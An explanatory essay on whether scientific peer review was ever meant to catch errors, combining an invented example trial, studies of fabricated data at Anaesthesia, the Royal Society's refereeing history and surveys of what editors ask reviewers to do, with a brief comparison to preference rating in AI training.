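# Was scientific peer review ever meant to catch errors?

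## What do reviewers do, and what would it mean to catch an error?

Peer review is the assessment of a scientific manuscript by experts in its field, usually before a journal publishes it. An editor picks the experts, known as reviewers or referees, and each writes a report recommending that the journal accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. By the 1990s few journals anywhere lacked peer review, according to the historian Melinda Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*. People disagree about whether reviewers were ever meant to find mistakes. Experimenters who deliberately put errors into manuscripts have found that reviewers miss most of them. Some editors and historians reply that reviewers are there to judge whether a paper is relevant and believable, and that checking it was never their task. Baldwin told an interviewer for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that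 the role of peer review "depends on who you ask". Whether a reviewer can catch an error also depends on where it is, since some errors are visible in the manuscript and others are in files that no reviewer opens.

### The path of one submission

Suppose that doctors at one hospital test a drug against nausea after surgery. They give it to 30 patients, give a placebo to 30 others, and send a medical journal a paper that calls the study a randomised trial. (The trial is invented.)

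An editor reads the paper first and may reject it without consulting anyone outside the journal, which is called a desk rejection. At *Nature* and its sister journals, this editor works in-house and has research experience, according to Springer Nature's *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*. Bramley (2024) reports in *Ask, and it shall be given you* that editors at *Anaesthesia* desk-rejected 44 of the 122 randomised trials submitted over nine months. Across journals, editors usually desk-reject a paper because it does not fit the journal or does not look competitive enough to send to reviewers, as Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) write in *The present and future of peer review*.

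If the editor doesn't reject the nausea trial outright, they look for reviewers. Aczel and colleagues cite figures showing that editors sent an average of 2.4 invitations for every reviewer they secured in 2018, up from 1.9 in 2013. It is also hard to find one person who can assess every part of a paper. An anaesthetist may know the drug well but have only a rough grasp of the statistics.

The reviewer reads the manuscript and any supplementary files, then writes a report on its strengths and weaknesses, often with a recommendation to accept, revise or reject it. *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), advises reviewers to find out before they start whether the journal expects them to review raw data, which suggests that they cannot assume either way. The guidelines also advise reviewers who suspect misconduct to tell the editor and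 not to investigate on their own.

Editors decide whether to publish a paper. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, part of the recommendations of an international committee of medical journal editors, says that a journal need not follow its reviewers' advice and that the editor may consider factors unrelated to quality, such as whether the paper suits the journal. Editors also often have to choose between reviewers who disagree. Across 45 studies, the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

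To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice it and mention it, and the editor has to act on the report. Experimenters usually measure the detection rate, which is the share of known errors that a reviewer mentions. The reviewer's recommendation is a poor substitute for this measure, because a reviewer can recommend rejecting a paper because the topic is boring, without noticing a wrong sum in the results. A rejected paper can also still be published elsewhere. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. Of the trials with false data, 24 were later published, 21 of them in other journals.

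### Judging a paper and verifying it

A reviewer can do different kinds of work on the nausea trial. One is to judge its importance by asking whether doctors need another drug of this type and whether the result is new. In its *Information for Referees*, for instance, the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* asks reviewers to consider originality, timeliness and significance alongside scientific excellence.

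To judge plausibility, a reviewer reads the paper and decides whether its methods and conclusions are credible. The reviewer asks whether the dose makes sense, whether the placebo was a fair comparison and whether the conclusions go beyond the results, but trusts the authors to have described their work honestly. Baldwin, in the interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, describes this trust as the normal attitude. A reviewer who starts from it will probably not search the data for signs of falsification.

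Verification means establishing that a claim is correct by redoing or tracing the work, for example by recomputing a figure, rerunning the code or checking a patient's entry against the hospital's records. ICMJE notes that some editors arrange part of this by asking an independent biostatistician to analyse a trial's data before they accept the paper, though requirements vary between journals. Verification often needs material that authors have not sent, but they are not always unwilling to share it. Of 68 trials that Bramley followed at *Anaesthesia*, 53 manuscripts had no statement on whether the patient data were available, yet when the journal asked, authors supplied the data for 59 of the 68. Bramley suspects that authors are more willing to share data with a journal that is deciding on their paper than with other researchers after publication.

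### Three faults in the nausea trial

We can now add some faults to the invented trial. Its methods section states that patients received the drug or the placebo in turn, in order of arrival. This method, called alternation, is not random. The doctor who enrols patients knows which treatment the next one will get and can, perhaps without quite meaning to, hold a frail patient back until the next placebo slot. The two groups then differ before treatment. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used standard for reporting trials, rules out describing such methods as "random" or even "quasi-random".

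A reviewer who knows what randomisation requires can find this fault by reading the methods, without any calculation or data, so a plausibility judgement is enough. Researchers do make this mistake. *10-year trend in quantity and quality of pediatric randomized controlled trials* covers 1,077 trials published in mainland China between 2002 and 2011, and in 113 of them the researchers had treated order of visit, card number or date of birth as randomisation. Another 803 trial reports mentioned "random allocation" and gave no method. Whether a reviewer can see the fault therefore depends partly on how much the authors disclose. If the nausea doctors had given no method, a reviewer could not have seen the alternation and could at most have asked how they allocated patients.

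The results table contains the next fault. It lists nausea in 12 of 30 patients on the drug and 18 of 30 on the placebo, with a p-value of 0.01. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. The rates are 40% and 60%, a difference of 0.20. If the drug did nothing, the best estimate of the common rate is 50%, and the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance gap between two such groups) is

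√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/30 + 1/30)) ≈ 0.13.

The observed difference is about 1.55 standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.12. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.20. Researchers conventionally call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so the paper's main claim is no longer supported.

An experienced reader might feel that 12 against 18 is thin evidence for a p-value of 0.01. That is a judgement of plausibility, and it may prompt a check, but only recomputing the p-value shows whether it is correct. Here the recomputation takes a few minutes and needs only the printed table. Errors of this kind get through review fairly often. Aczel and colleagues cite a finding that 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were incorrectly reported. Carlisle came across one submission in which 21 of 23 p-values were wrong.

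Finally, ten of the sixty patients do not exist. Someone copied ten rows of the spreadsheet and changed the ages. The averages and percentages in the paper look ordinary, and if the authors corrected the p-value to 0.12, the numbers would all be consistent, even with the invented patients included. A reviewer could not detect this by reading the paper or recomputing results from its table. They would need at least the spreadsheet with a row for each patient, which editors usually do not request and reviewers do not see, according to the news site Medical Brief.

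Carlisle's figures suggest that spreadsheets of patient-level data help reveal false data. Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). The gap probably overstates how much the spreadsheets helped, because the two groups were not alike. Until 2019 Carlisle asked for spreadsheets mainly when a trial already looked suspicious, and after that the journal routinely asked for them from the countries that submitted the most trials. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) re-examined 209 of the later submissions and found that all 35 trials that warranted retraction had patient data available, but the same caution applies to that result.

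A single case from Carlisle's paper is in some ways better evidence, because the same person examined the same trial, first as a manuscript and then as a spreadsheet. Carlisle edited the trial through five revisions, and *Anaesthesia* published it in March 2019. The journal requested the spreadsheet that same month. When Carlisle sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight, multiple copied blocks appeared.

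Even with the patient data from another trial, Carlisle did not notice repeated runs of numbers until the paper's fourth revision. A more careful fabricator would leave no repeats, and then someone would have to trace the patients back to the hospital. The article *Cochrane* describes an investigation of this kind. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles reviews of medical evidence, had a review showing that high doses of the drug mannitol reduced deaths after head injury. The investigation could not confirm that three of the trials in the review had ever taken place, and the reviewers rewrote it.

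A reviewer who judged only the importance of the nausea trial would have let all of these faults through.

### Honest error and fraud

Whether a fault is a mistake or a lie matters a great deal to the people involved, but it may not determine whether reviewers can catch it. US rules on federally funded health research (Code of Federal Regulations, *Research misconduct*, 2020) define fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them, and they exclude honest error from misconduct. The 2024 revision kept that exclusion.

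But whether a reviewer can see an error doesn't depend on whether it was deliberate. A reviewer who recomputes a p-value can find that it is wrong, but can't tell whether it was mistyped or deliberately improved. The US government's Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025) recommends that institutions examine the research record, which may include raw data and laboratory records, when they consider whether an error was honest. Honest errors can also be in data that a reviewer can't check. In Bramley's study, authors reported mistakes in their own manuscripts for six of 68 trials after the journal had merely asked for the patient data. Some authors may also not know that their data are false. In one of the trials Carlisle examined, the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the numbers.

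Baldwin says in the interview that peer review "is not set up to detect fraud". This seems right as a general rule, although several editors and research-integrity staff replied in the comments that they had seen reviewers catch fraud, and that journals handle such cases in private. If so, reviewers catch more fraud than the public record shows. Either way, the argument excuses a reviewer who missed the ten invented patients, but not one who read "alternately" in the methods section and let "randomised" stand in the title.

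### Meant by whom?

Aczel and colleagues open their article by saying that peer review "is intended to support scientific integrity, correct errors" and make decisions more democratic. They later report that researchers don't agree on its function. In the first statement, they don't specify whose intention this is, and there are at least three candidates.

Historians can search the archives for what the people who set up refereeing meant it to do. Baldwin writes that referees in the 1840s and 1850s advised the editor and did not necessarily have to judge whether findings were true. This is evidence against the idea that refereeing was originally meant to catch errors. It does not show what reviewers should do now, because the purposes of institutions change.

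Editors today also tell reviewers what they want from them. If they ask reviewers to check the statistics, a reviewer who accepts the nausea trial's p-value has fallen short, whatever the Victorians intended. If they ask only whether the paper is interesting and credible, the same reviewer may have done everything they wanted.

Readers also rely on peer review. A doctor who finds the nausea trial in a peer-reviewed journal may prescribe the drug, assuming that someone has checked the numbers. Baldwin told The Scholarly Kitchen that almost everyone agrees peer review should detect bad science and keep it out of print, and Aczel and colleagues write that trust in expert review gives the public a false sense of security. A reviewer can follow every instruction and the doctor will still be misled. In that case, the complaint is against whoever encouraged readers to expect a check without assigning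 anyone to do it.

### The same question in AI training

Companies that build AI systems rely on a similar kind of judgement, called preference rating, in which a person reads two or more AI outputs, typically answers to the same request, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people would prefer and scores them accordingly. They then adjust the AI system so that its answers score higher. The rater often gives one overall choice or score, called a holistic rating, without recording separately whether each claim is correct. Suppose one answer is a fluent summary of the nausea trial that includes the false p-value, and the other is clumsy but correct. If raters regularly prefer the fluent kind, the reward model will score such answers higher and training will push the system towards them. As with reviewers,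 whether those raters did their job badly depends on whether anyone had asked them to check the claims.

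## What was refereeing for before it became a check on quality?

Noah Moxham and Aileen Fyfe, who spent years studying the Royal Society's editorial records, argue that the usual account of how peer review began is wrong. In that account, Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in London in 1665 and wanted expert advice on which papers to print, so he started a practice that journals have followed ever since. The Society changed its editorial system several times, usually in response to attacks and once because printing cost too much, and it worried only occasionally about whether results were reliable. *What was the function of early peer review?*, a University of St Andrews essay that accompanied their study, dates the link between refereeing and quality control to the mid-twentieth century.

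### Oldenburg's journal

Oldenburg ran the *Transactions* as a private venture. He gathered material from his correspondents across Europe, translating and excerpting it, rather than waiting for authors to submit papers and picking the best. Baldwin (2017, *In referees we trust?*) adds that Oldenburg printed secondhand accounts of experiments and some of his own letters, rarely asked for outside opinions, and occasionally called himself the journal's "author".

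The Society scrutinised claims at its weekly meetings, where fellows (its elected members) watched experiments and argued about them. American Scientist's *After Peer Review* (2025) traces peer review to public demonstrations of experiments. If that is right, the journal was not yet part of peer review. Oldenburg carefully distinguished the journal's contents from the Society's own activity, and the Society published the research it sponsored in separate books.

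Gingras (2017), in *Peer review as conflict*, disputes this reading, pointing to a minute of the Society's Council from 1 March 1665, which said that the Council should license the *Transactions* for printing after some members had reviewed it. So the idea of reading a text before printing it was there from the start. But licensing was part of a system of state censorship meant to keep sedition and heresy out of print, and the Society seems to have done it casually. Its records rarely mention members looking over an issue of the *Transactions*. Historians know of only one work that the early Society refused to license, a 1679 treatise on bees that drew lessons in favour of monarchy from mistaken natural history. When the Council could not persuade Robert Hooke to cut the more speculative parts of *Micrographia* (1665), it settled for a disclaimer clearing the Society of responsibility for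 them.

Gingras also thinks the motive was the Society's reputation. In a reply printed with the letter, Baldwin agreed that historians should separate the modern system from the general habit of asking colleagues for their opinion. They disagree mostly about which of these should be called "peer review". Neither suggests that Oldenburg's readers were checking results.

### The committee and its advertisement

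After Oldenburg died in 1677, later secretaries went on editing the *Transactions* in a private capacity, but readers increasingly took it for the Society's own publication. John Hill, a botanist, apothecary and actor who had failed to become a fellow, took advantage of this in 1751. His *Review of the Works of the Royal Society* mocked weak papers going back to 1665. One, from 1703, described hunters in Ceylon who waded up to their necks in water with clay pots over their heads and pulled waterfowl under by the feet. Hill pretended to take the method seriously and proposed increasingly ridiculous improvements. The attack hurt the Society because readers assumed it had approved everything in the journal.

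The editor died soon afterwards, and in January 1752 the Council took control. Fyfe (2020), in *Editors, Referees and Committees*, quotes the Council's reasoning that careless selection of papers put "the Reputation of the Society" at risk and that a committee would add to the Society's "Credit and honour".

The new Committee of Papers was poorly equipped to find mistakes. Its members met about every six weeks, worked from abstracts, and voted by secret ballot under a rule against discussion. They could consult a fellow who knew the subject, but the minute books record only five referrals between 1780 and 1815, although informal consultation was common. Most of the filtering happened earlier. A paper could be read at a meeting only if a fellow "communicated" it, which meant vouching for it. This requirement kept out papers on perpetual-motion machines and squaring the circle. It also made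 rejection awkward, because turning down a paper implied that the fellow who vouched for it had judged badly. Around 1800 the Society printed about 65% of the papers read at its meetings.

From 1752 until 1957, every part of the *Transactions* opened with a notice called the "advertisement", in which the Society explained what publication meant. It promised "never to give their opinion, as a body, upon any subject". The committee chose papers because their subjects were important and unusual, or because the authors had treated them well. It took no responsibility "for the certainty of the facts, or propriety of the reasonings", which it left to the authors.

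The Society therefore published a paper to show readers that it was worth their attention. If the committee had received the invented nausea trial, it could have printed it because a new remedy for nausea was interesting. The Society would not have been responsible for the copied patients, which counted as "facts", or for the faulty randomisation, which counted as "reasonings".

The Society's advertisement is probably the best evidence for the view that editorial review was not originally meant to catch errors. However, the Society had good reasons to print a disclaimer no matter how carefully the committee read papers. It did not want its name attached to a claim that might turn out to be false, or used by inventors to promote their schemes. The advertisement also predates the system of written referee reports by eighty years, so it could not have been describing what referees did.

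The Society could have chosen differently, as the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris did. The Académie appointed small committees to report in writing on inventions and discoveries by outsiders, who could use a favourable report to help them get a patent. According to *Peer review: not as old as you might think* (Fyfe, 2015), these committees tried to verify the findings in the late eighteenth century by replicating them, sometimes through long experimental investigations. By the 1830s the Académie had given this up because it took too long, but nothing suggests that it had come to think replication pointless.

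### Written reports

By the 1820s some fellows wanted the Committee of Papers to read more closely. A reform group of 1827, which included the mathematician Charles Babbage, said the committee needed enough time to examine papers carefully and should write to authors where necessary. In 1830 the physician Augustus Granville, who had gone through the Society's minutes, argued that a committee of twenty-one could no longer judge papers from every specialised field.

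These complaints suggest that some people at the time cared whether papers were sound. But the reformers of 1827 also wanted a smaller, more distinguished Society of active researchers, and they saw a paper in the *Transactions* as a sign that its author deserved to belong. Examining papers carefully would have served that purpose too. Fyfe writes that the Society ignored their report.

The Royal Society instead took up an 1831 proposal from William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, that two fellows write and sign a report for publication on each paper submitted to the *Transactions*. According to Baldwin, Whewell hoped the reports would start scientific debates and provide copy for the Society's new periodical, the *Proceedings*. The first two referees were Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock, who disagreed so strongly about the paper they were reviewing that they had trouble drafting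 anything both would sign.

In November 1832 the Society's president, the duke of Sussex, announced that it would accept a paper for the *Transactions* only after a written report on its "fitness". Within a year the Society had dropped joint reports and stopped publishing them. It still required a written report, but this was now confidential and by a single referee, much like the reports reviewers write today.

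Nobody had settled what a referee's report should contain. Some reports were a single sentence long and others filled twenty closely written pages. Referees were unsure whether to criticise the paper or simply recommend a decision. In June 1833 one referee raised many objections to a paper by David Brewster about the eye, but left the verdict to the other referee. The Society published the paper.

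### What the Society asked its referees

For most of the nineteenth century the Society consulted referees about papers for the *Transactions* and seldom about those for the *Proceedings*. This makes more sense if refereeing was a way of protecting money and prestige than if it was mainly a check for errors, since the shorter papers in the *Proceedings* could be just as wrong. Papers in the *Transactions* were long, illustrated and expensive to print. They also brought their authors distinction, and from 1840 a fellow who had published one got a discount on life membership.

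In the 1890s, the Royal Society made considering publication costs an explicit part of the referee's job. Its treasurer, John Evans, warned the Council about rising costs in spring 1894. That December, the Society issued a letter of guidance asking referees whether a paper should appear in full or abridged, whether parts of it were unnecessary or "liable to give offence", and whether the author could manage with fewer illustrations. It also said that a *Transactions* paper should "mark a distinct step in the advancement of Natural Knowledge". The Council limited each paper to forty pages and £35 of illustrations but allowed exceptions, which authors regularly used. From 1907, the Society also sent referees an estimate of each paper's printing cost.

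Referees were not very good at this part of the job, as the University of St Andrews essay notes. In 1916, for example, the Society still printed 112 pages on the thymus and thyroid glands of marsupials.

*Managing the Growth of Peer Review at the Royal Society Journals, 1865-1965* (Fyfe, Squazzoni and colleagues, 2019) traces how the Royal Society worded its requests to referees. In the 1880s the Society asked for an opinion on a paper's "eligibility for publication", and from 1914 it asked referees to look for "approved merit". Neither phrase mentions correctness, but the Society didn't define them because it assumed that fellows, who met regularly and largely knew one another, would understand. A referee may well have thought that a paper with a serious mistake lacked merit. The wording therefore shows little more than that the Society didn't make finding errors a separate task.

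The same study covers 6,665 manuscripts submitted between 1865 and 1965. The Society published 12% of them in the *Transactions* and 78% in the *Proceedings*, and left 10% unpublished. Fellows had already vouched for all of these papers, so one would expect a low rejection rate. Still, for most manuscripts the practical question was which of the two journals would print them. Between about 1900 and 1930 the Society also began routinely sending *Proceedings* papers to a referee, which suggests that it had started to value refereeing for more than controlling the cost of long papers.

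### Errors that referees raised

Referees' reports are better evidence of their work than the letters they received. According to the St Andrews essay, nineteenth-century referees pointed out logical flaws and factual errors, and were also likely to complain when an author gave too little credit to earlier work. They were better placed to do this than the committee had been because, as Fyfe notes, a referee could take the time to read the whole text carefully.

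In this report's terms, Victorian referees made plausibility judgements, and they reported errors when they saw them. It is hard to say how many they missed. Fyfe and colleagues had to leave the text of the referees' reports out of their data because it was not available in machine-readable form. Even with a full count of the errors that referees mentioned, we could not calculate a detection rate without knowing how many errors the papers contained.

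Referees also rejected work that later proved valuable. In 1845 they turned down a paper by John Waterston on the physics of gases made of freely moving, elastic molecules. It stayed in the Society's archive until Lord Rayleigh, then the Society's secretary, published it in the *Transactions* in 1892. By then James Clerk Maxwell was famous for similar work. Rayleigh explained that learned societies are naturally reluctant to print "matter of uncertain value", and concluded that they were perhaps not the best outlet for highly speculative work by unknown authors.

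The case shows that referees were judging the content of papers, even though the Society said in its advertisement that it did not vouch for facts. But the standard Rayleigh described didn't require a referee to find a mistake. A referee could reject a paper, even a good one, because it was doubtful and might embarrass the Society.

### Journals without referees

Towards the end of the nineteenth century, some scientists began to expect more of refereeing. The physiologist Michael Foster complained of "veritable sewage" flowing into the pure stream of science. Baldwin sees such remarks as evidence of a new idea, that referees should protect the whole scientific literature and not just one society's reputation. This is earlier than the mid-twentieth-century date in the St Andrews essay, but the two are compatible if people first voiced the expectation around 1900 and most journals acted on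 it only decades later.

Most journals did not use referees in 1900. *Nature* and the *Philosophical Magazine*, both commercial journals, left decisions to their editors. They had to come out on a regular schedule, and their editors were usually more concerned with finding papers to print than with rejecting them. The *British Medical Journal*, which used referees from 1870, was an exception among independent journals. In France, the Académie des Sciences chose not to use referee reports when it founded its *Comptes rendus* in 1835, because it wanted to publish quickly. Refereeing had critics even inside the Royal Society. Henry Armstrong, a chemist and one of the society's vice-presidents, called it "an anachronism" in 1902.

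In 1936, Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent the American journal *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor, John Tate, sent back a critical report from an anonymous referee. Einstein replied that he had not authorised Tate to show the manuscript to specialists, called the comments erroneous, and took the paper elsewhere. The referee had objected to a paper whose conclusion was wrong, as physicists confirmed when they detected gravitational waves in 2015. Einstein's surprise at the report is understandable, since *Physical Review* did not referee every paper and had not sent out his previous submission for review.

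*In Referees We Trust?* (Baldwin, 2026) finds that contemporaries did not regard institutions that avoided refereeing as less reliable. Baldwin has also pointed out that *Nature* printed James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA without peer review. Readers of that issue had no reason to think that referees had vouched for anything in it.

### How refereeing came to vouch for results

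After the Second World War refereeing spread, at first largely because editors had too much to read. In the 1950s the editorial board of *Science* still refereed papers itself. Its members complained that this was "neither the best use of their time nor pleasant, satisfying work", and agreed to send papers to outside experts. In the 1960s *Physical Review* made it official policy to referee every paper. The heavier workload explains why editors wanted help, but not why scientists came to distrust unrefereed papers.

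Baldwin's explanation is political. US government spending on science grew about 25-fold in the years to 1953, and by the 1970s, with the economy in trouble, members of Congress were asking what the public got for the money. In March 1975 Senator William Proxmire began giving a monthly "Golden Fleece Award" for wasteful spending. The first two went to projects funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that awards research grants. Congressman John Conlan, who objected to a school social-science curriculum that the NSF had funded, demanded the full referee reports and the reviewers' names. He accused NSF staff of ignoring reviewers when it suited them.

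Congress held six days of hearings that July. Scientists and officials defended review by experts in much stronger terms than before, and one witness called it "an indispensable component" of funding decisions. The NSF agreed to give reviewers' opinions more weight and to show applicants the full reports, while keeping reviewers anonymous. According to Baldwin, scientists had found a way to be accountable for public money without letting politicians choose the projects, and the claim that only peer-reviewed science was legitimate spread from there.

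This argument was about grants. A grant proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, so its reviewers have no results to check. They can judge whether the question is important and whether the plan is credible. Scientists thus made their strongest public case for peer review where reviewers could not verify findings, and journals later benefited from the reputation peer review gained there.

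The term "peer review" also had other uses first. The *Oxford English Dictionary* dates it to 1967, and at first people in the US used it mainly for doctors assessing other doctors and for committees judging grant applications. The physician Irvine Page did not include refereeing at journals when he listed the term's meanings in a 1973 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Scientists and editors adopted the term for journals over the rest of the decade.

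Baldwin's account is persuasive about the United States but probably doesn't explain everything. In Britain, people were connecting refereeing with quality well before the NSF hearings. In 1957, the year the Royal Society stopped printing its advertisement, its assistant secretary told an association of librarians that "high-class refereeing" maintained the scientific quality of what learned societies published. In 1967 the Society dismissed a suggestion that it resume printing unrefereed papers in the *Proceedings*, as it had before the 1930s, because it feared "a degeneration of standards". So the hearings did not create the belief that referees protect quality, though they may have done more to make refereeing compulsory for any journal that wanted to be taken seriously.

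The later history of British journals fits this. David Davies made refereeing standard at *Nature* when he became editor in 1973, to raise the journal above accusations of cronyism and elitism. His concern was fairness, and a journal can treat its authors fairly while still printing many errors. *From mouthpiece of an emerging specialty to voice for high-quality research*, a history of the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, describes a similarly gradual change. For many years its editors alone decided what to publish, though they sometimes asked senior colleagues to look at a paper. The board did not approve a standing list of outside assessors until July 1972.

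In 1989 two British journals disagreed about how much to expect of peer review. Chemists announced that year that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, known as cold fusion, and Davies's successor at *Nature*, John Maddox, described peer review as essential scrutiny that research should pass before scientists announce it. The editors of *The Lancet* objected that Americans were asking "far too much" of peer review and insisted that their own reviewers were only advisers. According to Baldwin, *The Lancet* later used more referees anyway because it worried about losing American authors and readers.

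### How 1665 became the founding date

The story about Oldenburg became popular in the same period. In 1971 the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton published *Patterns of Evaluation in Science*, an influential study of refereeing at *Physical Review*. They wrote that the referee system "did not appear all at once", but they discussed the early Royal Society, which Merton had studied before, and then skipped to the twentieth century. Readers looking for the beginning of refereeing found 1665, and almost nothing to suggest that the practice had changed over the next three centuries. Baldwin adds that Zuckerman and Merton had misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters.

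Later writers repeated the date, and it has persisted. Retraction Watch's *The surprising (and brief) history of peer review as we know it* (2026), an interview with Baldwin about the new book, opens with a question about it. *Ideometrics*, a recent survey of methods for evaluating ideas, names Oldenburg's journal among the earliest examples of "peer-like evaluation", though it says his consultations were informal and inconsistent. At the Royal Society's 2015 conferences for the 350th anniversary of the *Transactions*, participants commonly assumed that peer review was as old as the journal and had always served as quality control. Fyfe reports that even Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal* who wanted to abolish peer review, shared the assumption.

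The archives suggest that editors took a procedure designed for other purposes and gradually expected more of it, without necessarily giving referees more time or more access to the underlying work. This history affects how people interpret missed errors today, which would look like the decay of an old safeguard if journals had relied on referees to guarantee quality since 1665.

Refereeing did not begin as a way of catching errors, at least at the Royal Society, which for two centuries printed a disclaimer of responsibility for the facts and reasoning in its papers. But Maddox's view of peer review in 1989 was as much a statement of purpose as the Council's in 1752, and the Council's does not have more authority because it came earlier. The people who ran the system kept changing what they wanted from it, so no founding intention can settle what a reviewer owes a journal today.

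## What do journals ask reviewers to do today?

A journal's written instructions are the clearest evidence of what its editors want from reviewers, but many journals publish none. In *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2015) searched the websites of 171 medical journals and their publishers and found no reviewer instructions for 95 of the journals. They also wrote to the editors, and 69 agreed to send the documents they give reviewers. Three refused because they considered the documents confidential.

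The team did this study in 2014, and some journals will have rewritten their instructions since. The study is still unusually direct evidence on whether editors ask reviewers to look for errors, because the researchers recorded which tasks editors requested and separately asked reviewers how important each task was.

### Reviewers rank their tasks

Chauvin and colleagues first collected every task that journals or published articles expected of someone reviewing a randomised trial. They found more than 200 and condensed them into 36. For example, they combined all the checks on randomisation, blinding and missing data into the single task of evaluating the trial's risk of bias (the chance that its design or conduct pushed the result away from the truth).

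They then asked 203 people who had reviewed at least one trial to sort the 36 tasks on a grid from −5 (less important) to +5 (more important). The grid had room for only a few tasks at either end, so nobody could rate everything as essential. The table gives the ranks for ten of the tasks. The first column also includes 38 people who were neither purely clinicians nor purely methodologists.

| Task | All reviewers | Clinicians | Methodologists |
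|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the risk of bias | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Judge whether the conclusion fits the results | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Evaluate the statistical analyses | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Evaluate the importance of the study | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Search for inconsistencies or errors | 16 | 21 | 17 |
| Check the sample size calculation | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Consider whether to suspect fraud | 21 | 15 | 30 |
| Recommend whether to publish | 22 | 20 | 23 |
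| Check figures and tables against the text | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| Compare the paper with the trial register | 32 | 31 | 28 |

The tasks at the top mostly involve judging plausibility. The tasks closest to verification, such as checking the tables against the text or the paper against the trial's entry in a public register, are in the middle or near the bottom. The 36 tasks did not include reanalysing the patients' data.

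Reviewers may still have thought errors important, since the grid forced them to rank tasks against each other, and searching for errors got an average score of 0.3, slightly above the midpoint. The tasks also overlap, so a reviewer who finds the nausea trial's wrong p-value while evaluating the statistics has also found an error. The participants may not be typical, since the researchers gathered nearly 8,000 email addresses but only 229 people completed the survey.

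### What editors request

Editors' stated priorities differed from reviewers'. While 63% of reviewers gave risk of bias a score of 2 or more, only 5% of editors clearly asked reviewers to assess it. Editors most often asked for a recommendation on publication, which 76% requested and 21% of reviewers scored 2 or more. No editor clearly asked reviewers to compare a paper with the trial register.

The 5% figure is easy to misread because it depends on a strict coding rule. One researcher read the instructions and counted a task only if the editor had clearly requested it. Requests to assess the randomisation procedure, the blinding or the handling of missing data counted towards risk of bias, but a request "to evaluate the quality of the study" did not. An editor who asked about quality in general terms presumably wanted to hear about alternation in the nausea trial, but would still be among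 the 95%. The paper also leaves unclear whether the percentages refer to all 171 journals or only to those whose instructions the team obtained.

An earlier survey gives a very different impression. Mark Ware (2008), in *Peer Review: benefits, perceptions and alternatives*, reports on 3,040 academics in all fields who answered questions for the Publishing Research Consortium, a group of publishers and their associations. Of the editors among them, 30% gave reviewers no checklist. The rest did, and 87% of their checklists included the study's methodology, so about 61% of all the editors asked about methods in a checklist.

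The two results are compatible if editors usually ask about methods but rarely say which faults to look for. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that editors leave out the details because they choose reviewers for their expertise and expect them to know what to examine. This is reasonable for an experienced trialist but riskier for someone with no training in reviewing, which was the case for about 30% of the reviewers in the study.

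Vague instructions can also leave a task undone because editors and reviewers each assume it is the other's job. Chauvin's team point out that this may happen with checking the trial register, and they cite a study in which only a third of reviewers had looked at the register and reported discrepancies. More detailed instructions would help only if reviewers read them, and Chauvin's participants ranked reading the journal's instructions 33rd out of 36.

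### What editors say they want

For *Journal editors' perspectives on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers*, Glonti, Boutron and colleagues (2019) interviewed 56 editors of biomedical journals, most of them editors-in-chief who did the job part-time. The editors most often said that reviewers should assess whether the methods were sound. They wanted reviewers to identify flaws, separate fatal ones from those the authors could fix, and point out claims that went beyond the results.

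These editors did expect reviewers to find errors, but how closely they expected reviewers to look depended partly on the journal's other resources. Some journals sent papers to a statistical reviewer by default. Others relied on ordinary reviewers to make up for what the editor didn't know. At one of these, a co-editor-in-chief said that statistical analysis was "not my strong point at all". If the nausea trial went to that journal and the reviewer assumed that the editor would check the p-value, nobody would check it.

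Most of the editors saw improving the manuscript as the reviewer's main purpose, ahead of filtering out bad papers. This gives reviewers a reason to report errors so that authors can correct them. But it also groups errors with unclear writing and missing references as things to improve. Improving a manuscript is a different aim from certifying that the published paper is correct.

Published writing about peer review has the same emphasis. Glonti, Cauchi and colleagues (2019), in *A scoping review on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers*, extracted 2,026 statements about reviewers' tasks from 209 articles and 13 other documents. The most common task, with 92 statements, was to judge whether the data support the authors' interpretation. Recommending whether to publish appeared in 74 statements, and determining the paper's validity or rigour in 69. Only eight mentioned assessing the accuracy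 of raw data or appendices.

These numbers show how often writers mentioned a task, and most of the articles were editorials and other opinion pieces. The researchers had also planned to examine journals' own guidelines, but left that for a separate study. Still, the pattern is similar to Chauvin's rankings. Writers commonly expected reviewers to judge whether a paper was valid, but rarely asked them to look beyond the manuscript to do so.

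### Soundness without importance

Journals also differ in whether they want reviewers to judge importance. Some, most famously the large open-access journal *PLOS ONE*, use soundness-only review, in which reviewers assess only whether the work is technically sound. A reviewer for a selective journal can recommend rejecting the nausea trial because doctors have enough drugs of this kind, without looking closely at the methods. A soundness-only journal doesn't accept that reason, so the reviewer has to address whether the trial was done properly.

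This makes it harder to argue that reviewers miss errors because they are busy judging relevance. The change would probably affect clinicians most, since they ranked importance second in Chauvin's study, while methodologists ranked it fourteenth.

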